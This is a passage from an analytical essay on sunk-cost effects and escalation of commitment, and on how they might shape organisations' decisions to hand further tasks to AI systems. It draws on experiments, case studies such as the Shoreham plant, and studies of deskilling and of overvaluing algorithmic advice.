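Sometimes continuing is bad for the organisation but good for the manager. Suppose a company could spend another $50,000 on a failing system, with a 10% chance of saving $200,000. The expected saving is only $20,000, so the company should stop. But the manager doesn't pay the $50,000, and continuing postpones the bad news for a year, with some chance of avoiding it. Unlike someone who chases a loss, the manager may therefore be acting rationally in their own interest. Economists call this an agency problem, and it is most serious when the manager knows the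 odds and the directors do not.

Kelly and Milkman cite research showing that senior bank managers hold on to loans they selected after those loans go bad, and that banks are more likely to give up on such loans when executives leave. The amount already lost is the same whoever is in charge, so sunk costs alone can't explain this. The evidence fits both self-justification and an agency problem, because an executive who leaves no longer has to defend the decision or protect a career at the bank.

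An agency problem can cause escalation, but escalation also happens without one. Stock analysts with extreme forecasts of a company's yearly earnings tend to make them more extreme after quarterly results prove them wrong. This makes their forecasts less accurate and reduces their chance of winning awards that bring higher pay, so an analyst who cared only about income would have corrected the forecast. The poker players played alone for their own bonus, so they had no employer to mislead, yet responsibility still affected them.

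Protecting a reputation is partly self-interest and partly self-justification. People often punish leaders for changing their minds, as when opponents of the presidential candidate John Kerry called him a "flip flopper" in 2004. A manager may continue a project they know should end, to avoid looking weak. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which overconfidence predicted escalation when decisions were public but not when they were private. People should feel the need to justify themselves in private too, so this result suggests that an audience matters.

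### Which causes have the most support?

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined the results of more than 160 studies to compare these explanations. They sorted the causes into four groups: project, psychological, social and structural. This division goes back to earlier work by Staw and Jerry Ross. *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, by Wallis and Wallis, describes what each group contains. Project causes include expected payoffs and future costs. Psychological causes include self-justification and the risk-taking that prospect theory describes. Social causes include status and how a decision looks to others. Structural causes include slow communication and political resistance to change.

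Sleesman and colleagues found that threats to a person's ego or reputation were among the strongest predictors of escalation. They also found support for money and time already spent, responsibility for the first decision, expertise, confidence and anticipated regret as predictors. They considered self-justification a good candidate for the central explanation.

Preference had only a small effect, which they thought too weak to explain the effect of responsibility. They also compared studies in which participants made the first decision themselves with studies that assigned one to them. If people persist because they like what they chose, escalation should be greater when they made the choice themselves, but it was not. This counts against the preference explanation, but it is also a problem for self-justification, because people should feel a stronger need to defend a choice they actually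 made.

These results show which causes published studies support, and most of the experiments used imaginary investments. The analysis also came out before Białek and colleagues failed to find the responsibility effect using Staw's own text. Some causes have been studied much less than others, and *The psychology of project termination* lists sunk costs, self-justification and completion as the three most studied. Limited support for a structural cause may therefore mean only that few people have tested it.

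Competition can make people escalate even when each person looks only at future costs. In the dollar auction, which Wallis and Wallis describe, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose you have bid 90 cents and a rival has bid $1. You lose 90 cents if you stop, but only 10 cents if you bid $1.10 and win, so raising looks sensible. Your rival can reason in the same way, and bids often climb far above $1, where nobody can profit.

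### What happens when bad news continues?

Most experiments stop after one decision, but managers often have to decide again every few months. Jackson and colleagues asked 110 students to make up to five decisions about a stealth plane that kept failing. After the first investment, students could abandon the plane or add an amount within a fixed range.

The estimated share of students who continued fell from 98% at the first opportunity to quit to 68% at the last. The amounts they invested shrank much faster. At the first decision, students could invest between $5 million and $10 million, and invested $6.3 million on average. At the fifth, the range was $1 million to $4 million, and those still investing put in an average of $1.06 million. A student who never quit and invested the average amount each time would have spent about $17.2 million. The required minimum for all five decisions was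 $15 million.

Jackson and colleagues found that students also became less confident and angrier with each round. Each extra point on a seven-point confidence scale raised the odds of continuing at the next decision by about 30%, though the estimate was imprecise. Anger did not predict what students did next. Many of those who stayed seem to have been reluctant to quit even though they didn't really believe in the plane. Their decisions had no financial consequences, and the experiment had no comparison group that started without an earlier investment, so it doesn't show which cause kept them going.

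Earlier experiments on repeated decisions had conflicting results. Jackson and colleagues describe one in which people invested heavily after the first bad result, cut back after the second, and then increased their investment again. In another, with ten decisions, people escalated at first and then steadily withdrew. A single cut in spending on a failing AI system is therefore weak evidence that an organisation is withdrawing from it.

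### From personal reasons to institutional ones

The main cause of escalation may change during a long project. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) tested an account of this kind. At first, people support a project because they expect it to succeed. When results disappoint, its backers want to defend their decision and protect their reputations. If the project lasts long enough, jobs, contracts and political alliances come to depend on it, and the organisation may continue it even after the original backers have left.

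The two had developed this account in an earlier study of Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. British Columbia's government went ahead with the fair while forecasts of its losses rose rapidly. Expected benefits to the province supported the plan at first. As the forecasts worsened, politicians' public commitment to the fair became more important, and eventually many other organisations had made plans that relied on it.

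Ross and Staw then studied the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, over 65 times the first estimate. The company then gave up the plant, which had never begun operating, in an agreement with the state. Ross and Staw concluded that the case supported their account, but it is only one case, and they were testing an account they had proposed themselves. In a history this long, it is also hard to tell whether a factor drove the decision or was merely present.

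The remedy may depend on timing. Putting a new manager in charge might stop a failing AI project in its first year, when the main obstacle is one person's reputation. It would probably do less after five years, when other departments have rebuilt their work around the system.

Later studies of organisations describe other reasons why people persist despite bad news. Sleesman's *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* summarises a 2018 review that he wrote with three colleagues. One study concerned an English hospital that kept unsafe practices for more than a decade despite complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. Its culture emphasised optimism, so staff concentrated on praise and dismissed evidence of failure. In other studies, managers were afraid to contradict chief executives, and outside analysts praised those executives for being bold. Founders also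 tended to persist when they saw their company as part of who they were.

None of these causes requires a large past investment. A hospital whose staff ignore bad news could keep a harmful practice that cost nothing to introduce.

Giving the decision to a group has mixed effects. Kelly and Milkman conclude that groups escalate less often than individuals, because someone is more likely to notice the problem, but go further when they do, because members who want to avoid conflict stop objecting. *The Impact of Group Dynamics on Escalating Commitment*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that individuals felt less committed in larger teams. That may make it easier to abandon a good project as well as a failing one.

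### Creating commitment on purpose

Some people use these tendencies deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said in 1981 that the industry could defeat its opponents by starting to build new plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time protesters challenged a plant's licence, the builders would have put so much into it that "no one in their right mind will stop us".

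Arkes and Blumer treat this as an attempt to exploit the sunk-cost effect. But the plan could also work on people who ignore sunk costs. Finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one, so early construction strengthens the case for continuing even under the forward-looking rule. By building first, the industry could avoid a debate about whether the whole plant was worth its full price. The plan could still fail, as it did at Shoreham after the owners had spent billions.

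Companies also create commitment on a smaller scale. In the "low-ball" technique, a seller gets a customer to agree to buy a car at a discount and then withdraws the discount. Many customers still buy the car. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this from the sunk-cost effect because the customer has made a promise but hasn't yet spent anything. Wallis and Wallis suggest that free trials and introductory prices work in a similar way, since companies hope that people who have started using a product will later accept terms they would have refused at first. A free trial of an AI system could involve both kinds of commitment. The licence costs nothing, but the customer may spend weeks connecting the system to its records and training staff before the first bill arrives.

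## How could earlier spending make the next handover look better?

Suppose the office whose AI system drafts replies to customers is deciding whether to let it settle refund claims as well. Its earlier spending could make the idea look better in four ways. The manager may want the earlier money to pay off and so judge the new task too favourably, which is the sunk-cost effect. The office may also have connected the system to its customer records, which makes refunds cheaper to set up. Spending on one handover that makes a later one cheaper or more useful is called a complementary investment. Staff may have left or lost practice since the system arrived, which makes it more expensive to rely on people. And the office has learned from a year of drafting what the system does well and badly.

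Only the sunk-cost effect is an error at the moment of choice. The other three change future costs and benefits, or what the office knows about them, so they count under the forward-looking rule. The office can still misjudge how large these effects are.

The four explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because each predicts that organisations that have spent more on AI will hand over more. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a review essay, describes an animal experiment that solved a similar problem. Some mother mice had been raising eight pups and others four. A few hours before a male intruder arrived, the experimenters took four pups away from some of the larger litters. Those mothers defended their remaining four no harder than mothers who had only ever had four, even though they had invested more in the past. Arkes and Blumer used the same logic when they sold identical theatre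 tickets at random prices. A clean test for AI would need offices that had paid different amounts but had the same system, staff and knowledge.

### A chain of four handovers

A hypothetical company could hand over four tasks to AI, one after another. Each handover has a new cost and a benefit compared with leaving the task to staff. One manager follows the forward-looking rule. Another counts a tenth of everything the company has spent on AI so far as an extra benefit of each new handover.

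| Handover | Benefit | New cost | True gain | Past spending | Added appeal | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 250 | +50 | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| 2 | 200 | 220 | −20 | 250 | +25 | +5 |
| 3 | 150 | 190 | −40 | 470 | +47 | +7 |
| 4 | 120 | 180 | −60 | 660 | +66 | +6 |

The unbiased manager stops after the first handover, with the company 50 ahead, while the biased manager takes all four and leaves it 70 behind. Each step looks slightly profitable to her, even as the true losses grow, because the money spent on bad handovers makes the next one more appealing. By the end she has spent 840, so a fifth handover could lose almost 84 and still look worthwhile.

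The result depends on how much weight she gives past spending. If the weight is below 8%, the second handover looks bad to her and she stops where the unbiased manager does. She takes all four only if the weight is above about 9.1%. None of the experiments described so far gives a figure for this weight, so the chain shows how a small bias could add up, but not how often it does.

The bias might work through optimism instead. Students in Arkes and Blumer's study rated a project's chance of success about a fifth higher when the company had already invested in it. If the manager overrates every benefit by a fifth, the second handover seems to bring 240 for a cost of 220, and she accepts it. The third seems to bring 180 for a cost of 190, so she stops with a net gain of 30. To accept the fourth, she would have to overrate its benefit by more than half. As the remaining tasks become less suitable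 for AI, a constant level of optimism therefore stops being enough to make her accept the next handover, whereas a bonus that grows with spending remains enough.

### When would the bias apply?

The manager in the chain has to feel that money spent on one task is at stake in another. The philosopher Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, points out that this feeling is selective. Nobody who has paid for fire insurance feels pressure to burn the house down to get some use out of the policy. Doody also compares two people who each hold a $100 opera ticket and would rather stay home. One bought the ticket on purpose. The other asked the ticket office to change a large bill and was mistakenly given the ticket instead of a $100 bill. Both have lost $100, but Doody would feel pressure to go only in the first case.

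This is one philosopher's intuition about an invented case, but it suggests that an AI feature that came unrequested with a software renewal would create less pull than one the manager chose. How a company groups its tasks could matter too. If the manager in the chain counts only the money spent on the task just before, the second handover still looks like +5, but the third looks like −18 and she stops. Putting every task into one "AI programme" with a single budget makes it easier to count all the earlier spending.

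The bias should also be stronger in someone who feels responsible for the earlier spending, but the evidence is mixed. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) call the effect of involvement in the first decision a robust finding. That is hard to reconcile with the failed attempts to repeat Staw's experiment.

Bad results matter more to the argument, because escalation, self-justification and loss-chasing all require something to have gone wrong. But in the chain, the second handover follows a success. If the bias starts only after bad results, the manager stops at +50 and the later losses never happen. For the chain to start, past spending alone must sway her, and experiments with real stakes have usually found that effect to be small or absent. Once the second handover has lost 20, she has a failure to explain away, and escalation can lead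 to further handovers.

When an AI system is doing well, sunk costs are probably a minor reason for giving it more work, because good results would also persuade a newcomer who had spent nothing. A more likely mistake is to assume that a system that drafts well will also settle refunds well. This can produce the same losses. Telling the manager to ignore past spending would not prevent it, but testing the system on old refund claims might.

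### Reputation and limited budgets

Doody argues that honouring sunk costs is sometimes rational. Someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and then stays at home has done worse than if they had stayed at home and kept the money. Doody calls this "diachronic misfortune", meaning that a series of choices has turned out worse than another series the person could have chosen. Going to the opera hides the misfortune, because the person can plausibly claim to have wanted to go all along. People depend on others who judge whether they would make good partners, so Doody thinks it is reasonable to care about having a believable and flattering story. That can make it rational to honour the sunk cost, provided that nothing more important outweighs this reason.

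In a company, this argument has an agency problem, because the manager keeps a good reputation while the company pays for the decision. The argument is therefore a better defense of the manager than of the decision.

An organisation can have a reputation of its own to protect, though. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that past costs can rationally influence choices through reputation, the information they carry, and limits on money and time. For example, a supplier may put more effort into a joint project with a client known for finishing what it starts. Past spending can also narrow an organisation's options. If an office has $30,000 left, it can extend its current system for $20,000 but can't buy a better one for $60,000, so the extension may be its best choice.

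### When earlier work makes the next task cheaper

Suppose work done for the first handover cuts the cost of the second from 220 to 150, and the other figures stay the same. The second handover then gains 50, so even a manager who ignores sunk costs should take it, and the company ends up 100 ahead. A manager who foresaw the saving could reasonably have accepted a loss of up to 50 on the first handover. The third handover still loses 40 unless its cost also falls.

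People can easily count this kind of saving twice. An estimate of 150 already includes everything the earlier work contributes. If the manager then adds that it would be a shame to waste the first 250, she is counting that contribution again.

Some evidence from American factories suggests that earlier technology spending makes it easier to adopt AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, of which 22.8% reported using any AI in 2021. Plants with newer tools, such as cloud computing and software that makes predictions from data, were more likely to use AI. Older computer systems kept on site did not predict AI use in the same way.

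We would expect this if companies adopt AI where earlier purchases make it useful, since the old systems also cost money. But a sunk-cost effect that fades within a year or so, as the theatre experiment suggested, would also favour recent purchases. Some managers may also buy all kinds of new technology simply because they like it. The survey is therefore consistent with complementary investment but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

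### The cost of going back

Suppose a company has handed a task from staff to an AI system whose worse work will cost it 60 in total, and returning the task to people would cost 100 in hiring and retraining. The company should leave the task with the system, because losing 60 is better than paying 100. But it should not have handed the task over in the first place, since keeping the staff would have avoided both costs. If the system's worse work instead costs 60 every year, returning the task to people pays for itself after 20 months.

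If taking a task back from an AI system would be very difficult, a manager is justified in leaving it there. That difficulty alone doesn't justify handing over another task, and a careful manager would see it as a reason for caution, because the new handover may be just as hard to reverse.

Earlier spending can affect the next handover indirectly, without anyone honouring a sunk cost, if the same people do both tasks. The second handover in the chain, of refunds, had a benefit of 200 and a cost of 220. If staff who have stopped drafting replies lose touch with customers and become 30 worse at settling refunds, the AI system's advantage over them rises to 230 even though the system has not improved. Handing over refunds would then gain 10, so the manager would be right to do it. Yet the company would end up 20 worse off than if the staff had kept their skill and the refunds.

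### Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

Whether this happens depends on how quickly people lose ability when AI does part of their work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In each, one group worked through problems with an AI assistant that could supply the answers, while the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

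| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably overstated. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

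In that experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder and using AI again becomes more tempting. Each handover would then make the next more likely, but the experiments did not test this. They lasted about 15 minutes, and the unaided group had practised on 5 to 12 problems, depending on the experiment, that the AI group could hand off. The results may therefore reflect missed practice more than the loss of an established skill.

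Most evidence from experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients before to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

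The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes over time could still explain the fall, because the two periods were not randomised.

If the fall in unaided performance is real, it strengthens the case for using AI in every examination. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With a 6-point fall in unaided performance, AI's advantage could reach 14 points even if the AI did not improve. This sum is rough because it combines different studies, and some research in ordinary clinics has found no benefit from AI.

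A newer trial offers more encouraging evidence about returning to work without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of patients before AI and 30.0% after its removal. Neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors showed a significant change.

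The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it easier to go back to working without it. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five points. All 13 doctors also stayed in their jobs and kept doing examinations. A company that has dismissed the people who did a task, or stopped training new ones, can't expect the same recovery.

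### What past results can teach

An organisation can learn something about the next task from a year of using an AI system, so optimism after past spending may be sensible. In a 2007 paper quoted at length in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and colleagues consider a project that will take an unknown amount of money to complete. The decision to continue depends on the chance that the next payment will complete the project, given that the earlier ones did not. They show that past spending is irrelevant to a rational investor only if this chance stays constant.

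Suppose a software fault will take between one and four attempts to fix, with each number equally likely. The first attempt has a 25% chance of working. The chance rises to 33% after one failure, 50% after two and 100% after three. In this case, having spent more without success is a reason to continue.

The same reasoning can favour stopping. Suppose there is an even chance that the fault can't be fixed at all, and that otherwise each attempt works half the time. The first attempt again has a 25% chance of success, but this falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two. So a manager who says "we have already put so much into this" may have a good or bad argument, depending on which kind of problem the company has. If a system keeps making the same mistake after several rounds of work, the second kind seems more likely.

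Managers also have to decide whether the results are bad. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, argued that many escalation experiments had not shown people a truly failing course of action. Participants may have kept investing because the feedback was unclear. In Bowen's experiment with 208 students, those who saw the situation as unclear invested more, while those who saw it as plainly negative stopped. Students also invested less in an underperforming project when they had a standard to judge it by.

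A later laboratory study, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, supports this account. Participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some received clear feedback at first and others unclear feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with unclear feedback increased their spending. That could be reasonable, since people who have seen results vary have less reason to trust the latest ones. It also means a confusing start can make people respond less to later bad news.

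Many AI systems give mixed results like these, so continuing for another quarter may be a reasonable response to uncertainty. That decision is harder to justify if the organisation could easily have found out how well the system was working, for example by checking a sample of replies, and chose not to.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* takes the defence of persistence further, arguing that people who always switch to the most promising new project may never finish anything, and so never learn what their choices were worth. It concludes that there is little evidence that sunk-cost behaviour harms individuals, and that the convincing cases come from large organisations, where competition and divided interests may be the real causes. Ronayne's lottery tickets are a small counterexample, because the people who kept the worse ticket had nothing to learn from keeping it.

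### Early losses before later gains

New technology can lower an organisation's productivity before raising it. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, because a graph of performance dips and then climbs above its starting point. If AI follows this pattern, bad early results are a poor reason to stop using it.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data on AI use in 2017 and 2021 and found signs of a J-curve in manufacturing. Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% less output from the same labour, equipment and materials. A method meant to isolate causation gave a loss of about 44%, but this estimate applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Plants also held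 more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that they were reorganising their work.

The early adopters that survived grew faster later, on average. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021.

When a system's losses come before its gains, a company can rationally continue with much less confidence than it needed to begin. Suppose the system loses 100 in its first year and 50 in its second, then either gains 240 in total or gains nothing. Before starting, the company needs at least a 62.5% chance of the gain to break even on average. After the first year, the 100 is gone whatever happens, so the company needs only about a 21% chance to justify the second year.

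During the dip, a project that will never recover looks the same as one that will. The average gains come from businesses that lasted long enough to show them, and the data do not show when the turning point comes. Waiting does not always help, either. About half of the productivity loss at older plants was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well, and those plants might need to bring the practices back. The data also cover only factory AI up to 2021, so the timing could be quite different for an office using a large language model.

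The J-curve mainly supports keeping a system through its first difficult period. It gives less reason to hand over another task, which may start its own dip before the first task has recovered. A company that hands over refunds while the drafting system is still causing problems also has more trouble telling which of the two is losing money.

### Small trials as options

Companies often try to avoid these problems by paying for a small trial, learning from it, and then deciding whether to make the larger investment. The choice to invest later is called a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price without any duty to do so.

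Suppose the benefit of the second handover in the chain, which averaged 200, is equally likely to be 300 or 100, and the cost is still 220. Without more information, going ahead loses 20 on average. If a trial reveals the true benefit first, the company can go ahead when it would gain 80 and refuse when it would lose 120. It then gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 40, so a trial costing up to 40 is worth running.

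That value depends on the company being willing to refuse a handover. If it goes ahead whatever the result, it still loses 20 on average, plus the cost of the trial. If the trial costs 30, the company must refuse at least five out of six bad handovers to break even.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often find it hard to refuse a project more funding. Financial options have a market price and an expiry date, but business projects usually have neither. A failed trial shows only that one approach did not work in one setting with the time and money available, so a project's supporters can always propose another approach or another customer. Adner and Levinthal call this the impossibility of proving failure. They add that senior executives may see a project as one option among many, while its managers' careers depend on it. At one technology firm,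 people used the term "death row" for projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but that continued anyway.

The same difficulty appears in Doody's opera example, where a person may buy a ticket just to have the option of going and still feel pressure to go on the night. Calling an AI trial an option does not guarantee that the manager will feel free to drop it.

Adner and Levinthal recommend strict deadlines, fixed milestones and a narrow purpose for each project. They acknowledge that a company following these rules may throw away something useful it discovered. For example, an office that tests AI on refunds might find that the AI is poor at settling claims but good at spotting fraud, and a strict rule would end the trial before anyone could pursue the second use.

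In *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, Zardkoohi (2004) disputes this worry, arguing that escalation occurs mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms. Several of the best-known cases fit this claim. A government ran Expo 86, a regulated utility built Shoreham, and the studies of bad loans come from banks. The "death row" projects are an anecdotal counterexample from a technology firm. Neither side measured how often companies abandon their options. Many organisations now adopting AI, such as hospitals and public agencies, are also outside the group Zardkoohi considers safe.

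Zardkoohi also argues that when returns are volatile, a company needs flexibility over when to use its option, so a fixed deadline could end a trial just when waiting is most valuable. This disagreement is especially hard to resolve for AI. A new version of a system may fix the fault that made a trial fail, which is a real reason to wait. But another new version will usually follow, so the manager of a failing trial will almost always have a reason to extend it.

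## Do people rely more on AI once they have paid for it or worked on it?

People seem to follow advice more closely when they have paid for it, but the main evidence concerns advice from other people. In experiments with AI, people have overpaid for an algorithm's forecasts, which is a different mistake from relying on something because they have already paid for it. In studies of effort, it is hard to separate the effects of attachment from those of skill. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether spending more on an AI system makes people more willing to give it a new task.

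### Advice people have paid for

In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) asked 73 students to estimate the dates of events in US history, such as the Cuban missile crisis. They earned 40 cents for each answer within ten years of the right date. After answering 15 questions alone, they could look at another student's guess for each one and revise their answers. They then did the same with 15 new questions. The other students' guesses were free for one set of questions and cost $4 in total for the other, and Gino varied which came first. Participants knew that all the guesses came from other students, so the price gave them little reason to expect better ones.

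Gino measured how much weight students gave to advice, from 0 if they kept their first answer to 1 if they adopted the advice. The average weight was 0.46 for free advice and 0.72 for paid advice. The best weight is usually around 0.5 when the adviser knows about as much as the person being advised, so students who had paid relied on the advice too much.

Nearly everyone took the free advice, but only 41 students bought the paid advice, so the buyers may have been people who trust advice more in general. However, those 41 gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4. This check is weaker than it looks, because the published statistics imply that the formal test used complete data from only about ten of them. A second experiment removed the choice by giving all 88 participants both kinds of advice and making them pay the $4. They gave paid advice a weight of 0.62, against 0.42 for free advice.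 *We're more likely to listen to expensive advice* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that raising the price increased the weight further in a final experiment.

If the effect carries over to AI, an office that pays for its system may check the system's drafts less carefully than an office using an equally good free one. The effect would not make the paying office more willing to give the system a new task.

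One reason for caution about these data is that Gino was accused in 2021 of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). A Harvard investigation found that her research on why people lie and cheat relied on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). The university revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a judge ruled against her on all eight claims in her lawsuit against Harvard. She has asked him to reconsider his ruling on one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

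None of this shows that the data on advice are false. But Gino has posted no statement on *Living #136*, a Many Co-Authors page where she could explain where the data came from, and there seems to be no published replication. Gino describes two earlier studies by other researchers that also found people used advice more after paying for it. The advisers in those studies were experts, though, so participants may have had good reason to think the advice was valuable.

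### Paying too much for an algorithm's forecasts

Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, studied what people will pay for advice from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 311 students at the University of Osaka saw graphs of a company's share price over a year and predicted the price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. Participants forecast ten graphs alone, then repeated them with the chance to buy a second opinion on each. Depending on the group, the second opinion came from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or students who had done the task before. The analysts' and students' forecasts were each averaged across about 200 people.

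The researchers measured how much people valued the advice by asking for the most they would pay for it, from 0 to 10 points. For each graph, a computer drew a price at random. Anyone whose maximum was at least that high bought the forecast at the drawn price, and everyone else went without. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because someone who valued a forecast at 4 points could end up paying 6 for it after naming 7, or miss a chance to buy it for 3 after naming 2.

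| Source of the forecast | Average maximum offer (points) | How far buyers moved towards it (0 to 1) | Buyers' gain in accuracy (points) | Buyers' gain or loss after paying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | +0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | +0.94 | −2.17 |
| Earlier students | 3.02 | 0.57 | +1.21 | −1.43 |

Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecast, although it helped them least. The difference from their offers for the analysts was only borderline significant, but the losses were clear. People in the algorithm group improved by about half a point on their second attempt even when they did not see the forecast, so buying it seems to have added nothing. They would have had to offer zero to avoid a loss on average.

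After seeing their results, participants repeated the procedure with ten new graphs and still overpaid. Hanaki and colleagues thought this might be because the feedback was too limited, or because people were spending points they had been given. In February 2026 they ran a second experiment with 201 participants, who first earned their points by doing a tedious on-screen slider task. After each of 20 graphs, everyone learned how accurate the advice had been and how buying it had affected their score, or would have affected it if they had relied on the advice entirely.

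Opening offers were lower this time, at about 3.0 points for the algorithm and 3.8 for the analysts in the groups that read the same descriptions as before. Offers for the algorithm then fell by roughly 0.04 points a round. Participants still overpaid, because they were also getting better at forecasting alone, so the advice helped them less. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm's forecasts did not detectably improve accuracy, and people who bought them lost even more than before.

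After receiving feedback, participants offered more for the algorithm if it had made their forecasts more accurate, but their offers did not depend on whether the improvement had been worth the price. An office could make the same mistake by counting how many replies its AI system drafts correctly without comparing the time saved with what the system costs.

### Is overpaying a sunk-cost effect?

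Participants made their first offer before they had paid anything, so sunk costs can't explain why it was too high. They expected too much from the forecasts. A manager with the same expectations could give an AI system a task that staff should have kept.

In the second experiment, the number of forecasts people had already bought did not predict how much they offered for the next one. Those who had bought more of the algorithm's forecasts followed each new one slightly less. If sunk costs had mattered, earlier purchases should have made people keener on the next forecast. The results are only weak evidence against such an effect, because each purchase covered a single graph and left nothing that people could later feel they were wasting.

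The random prices allow a better test. Suppose two people each offer up to 6 points for the same forecast, and the computer charges one of them 1 point and the other 5. They value the forecast equally, and both know the price is unrelated to its quality. If paying for advice makes people rely on it more, the one who paid 5 should move further towards the forecast.

In their main text, Hanaki and colleagues relate how closely people followed the forecasts to the maximum they had offered, not to the price they paid. They found no relationship in the first experiment. In the second, people who offered more for the algorithm's forecast also followed it more closely, but perhaps only because they trusted it more. Comparing people who offered the same maximum but paid different prices would give an AI version of Gino's experiment. But the sums were small (at most 60 yen for a forecast in the first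 experiment), so we would learn little about larger investments if that comparison showed no effect.

### Does working on an AI tool create attachment?

People also put effort into AI tools by correcting results, rewording requests and learning the tools' weaknesses. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is weak evidence that people become attached to forecasts they have worked on, because changing a number takes very little work. People may simply like to have the final say or to be able to fix an obvious error.

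In *Beware of artificial intelligence’s ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021), participants could adjust an algorithm's stock forecasts as much as they liked. On average, they relied on a poor algorithm about as much as on a good one, so being able to adjust the forecasts did not help them tell the two apart. People with forecasting experience relied less on the algorithm than beginners did. But their experience was in forecasting, not in using the algorithm, so the result does not show what happens when people invest in learning a tool.

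For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of software developers at a large multinational company. The developers in each pair worked on the same team, had similar seniority and used the same programming language, but one used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks in spring 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days, and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5. When the tool failed, frequent users tended to change their approach and try again, while infrequent users more often gave up quickly.

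A sunk-cost effect could produce this difference, because frequent users have put in more practice that they would not want to waste, but so could skill. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and another attempt with the AI tool takes ten minutes. If a practised user has a 30% chance of success, trying again saves 18 minutes on average, which is more than the ten minutes it takes. If a beginner has a 10% chance, it saves only six minutes, so the beginner should stop. The practised user looks more attached to the tool, even though both are following the forward-looking rule.

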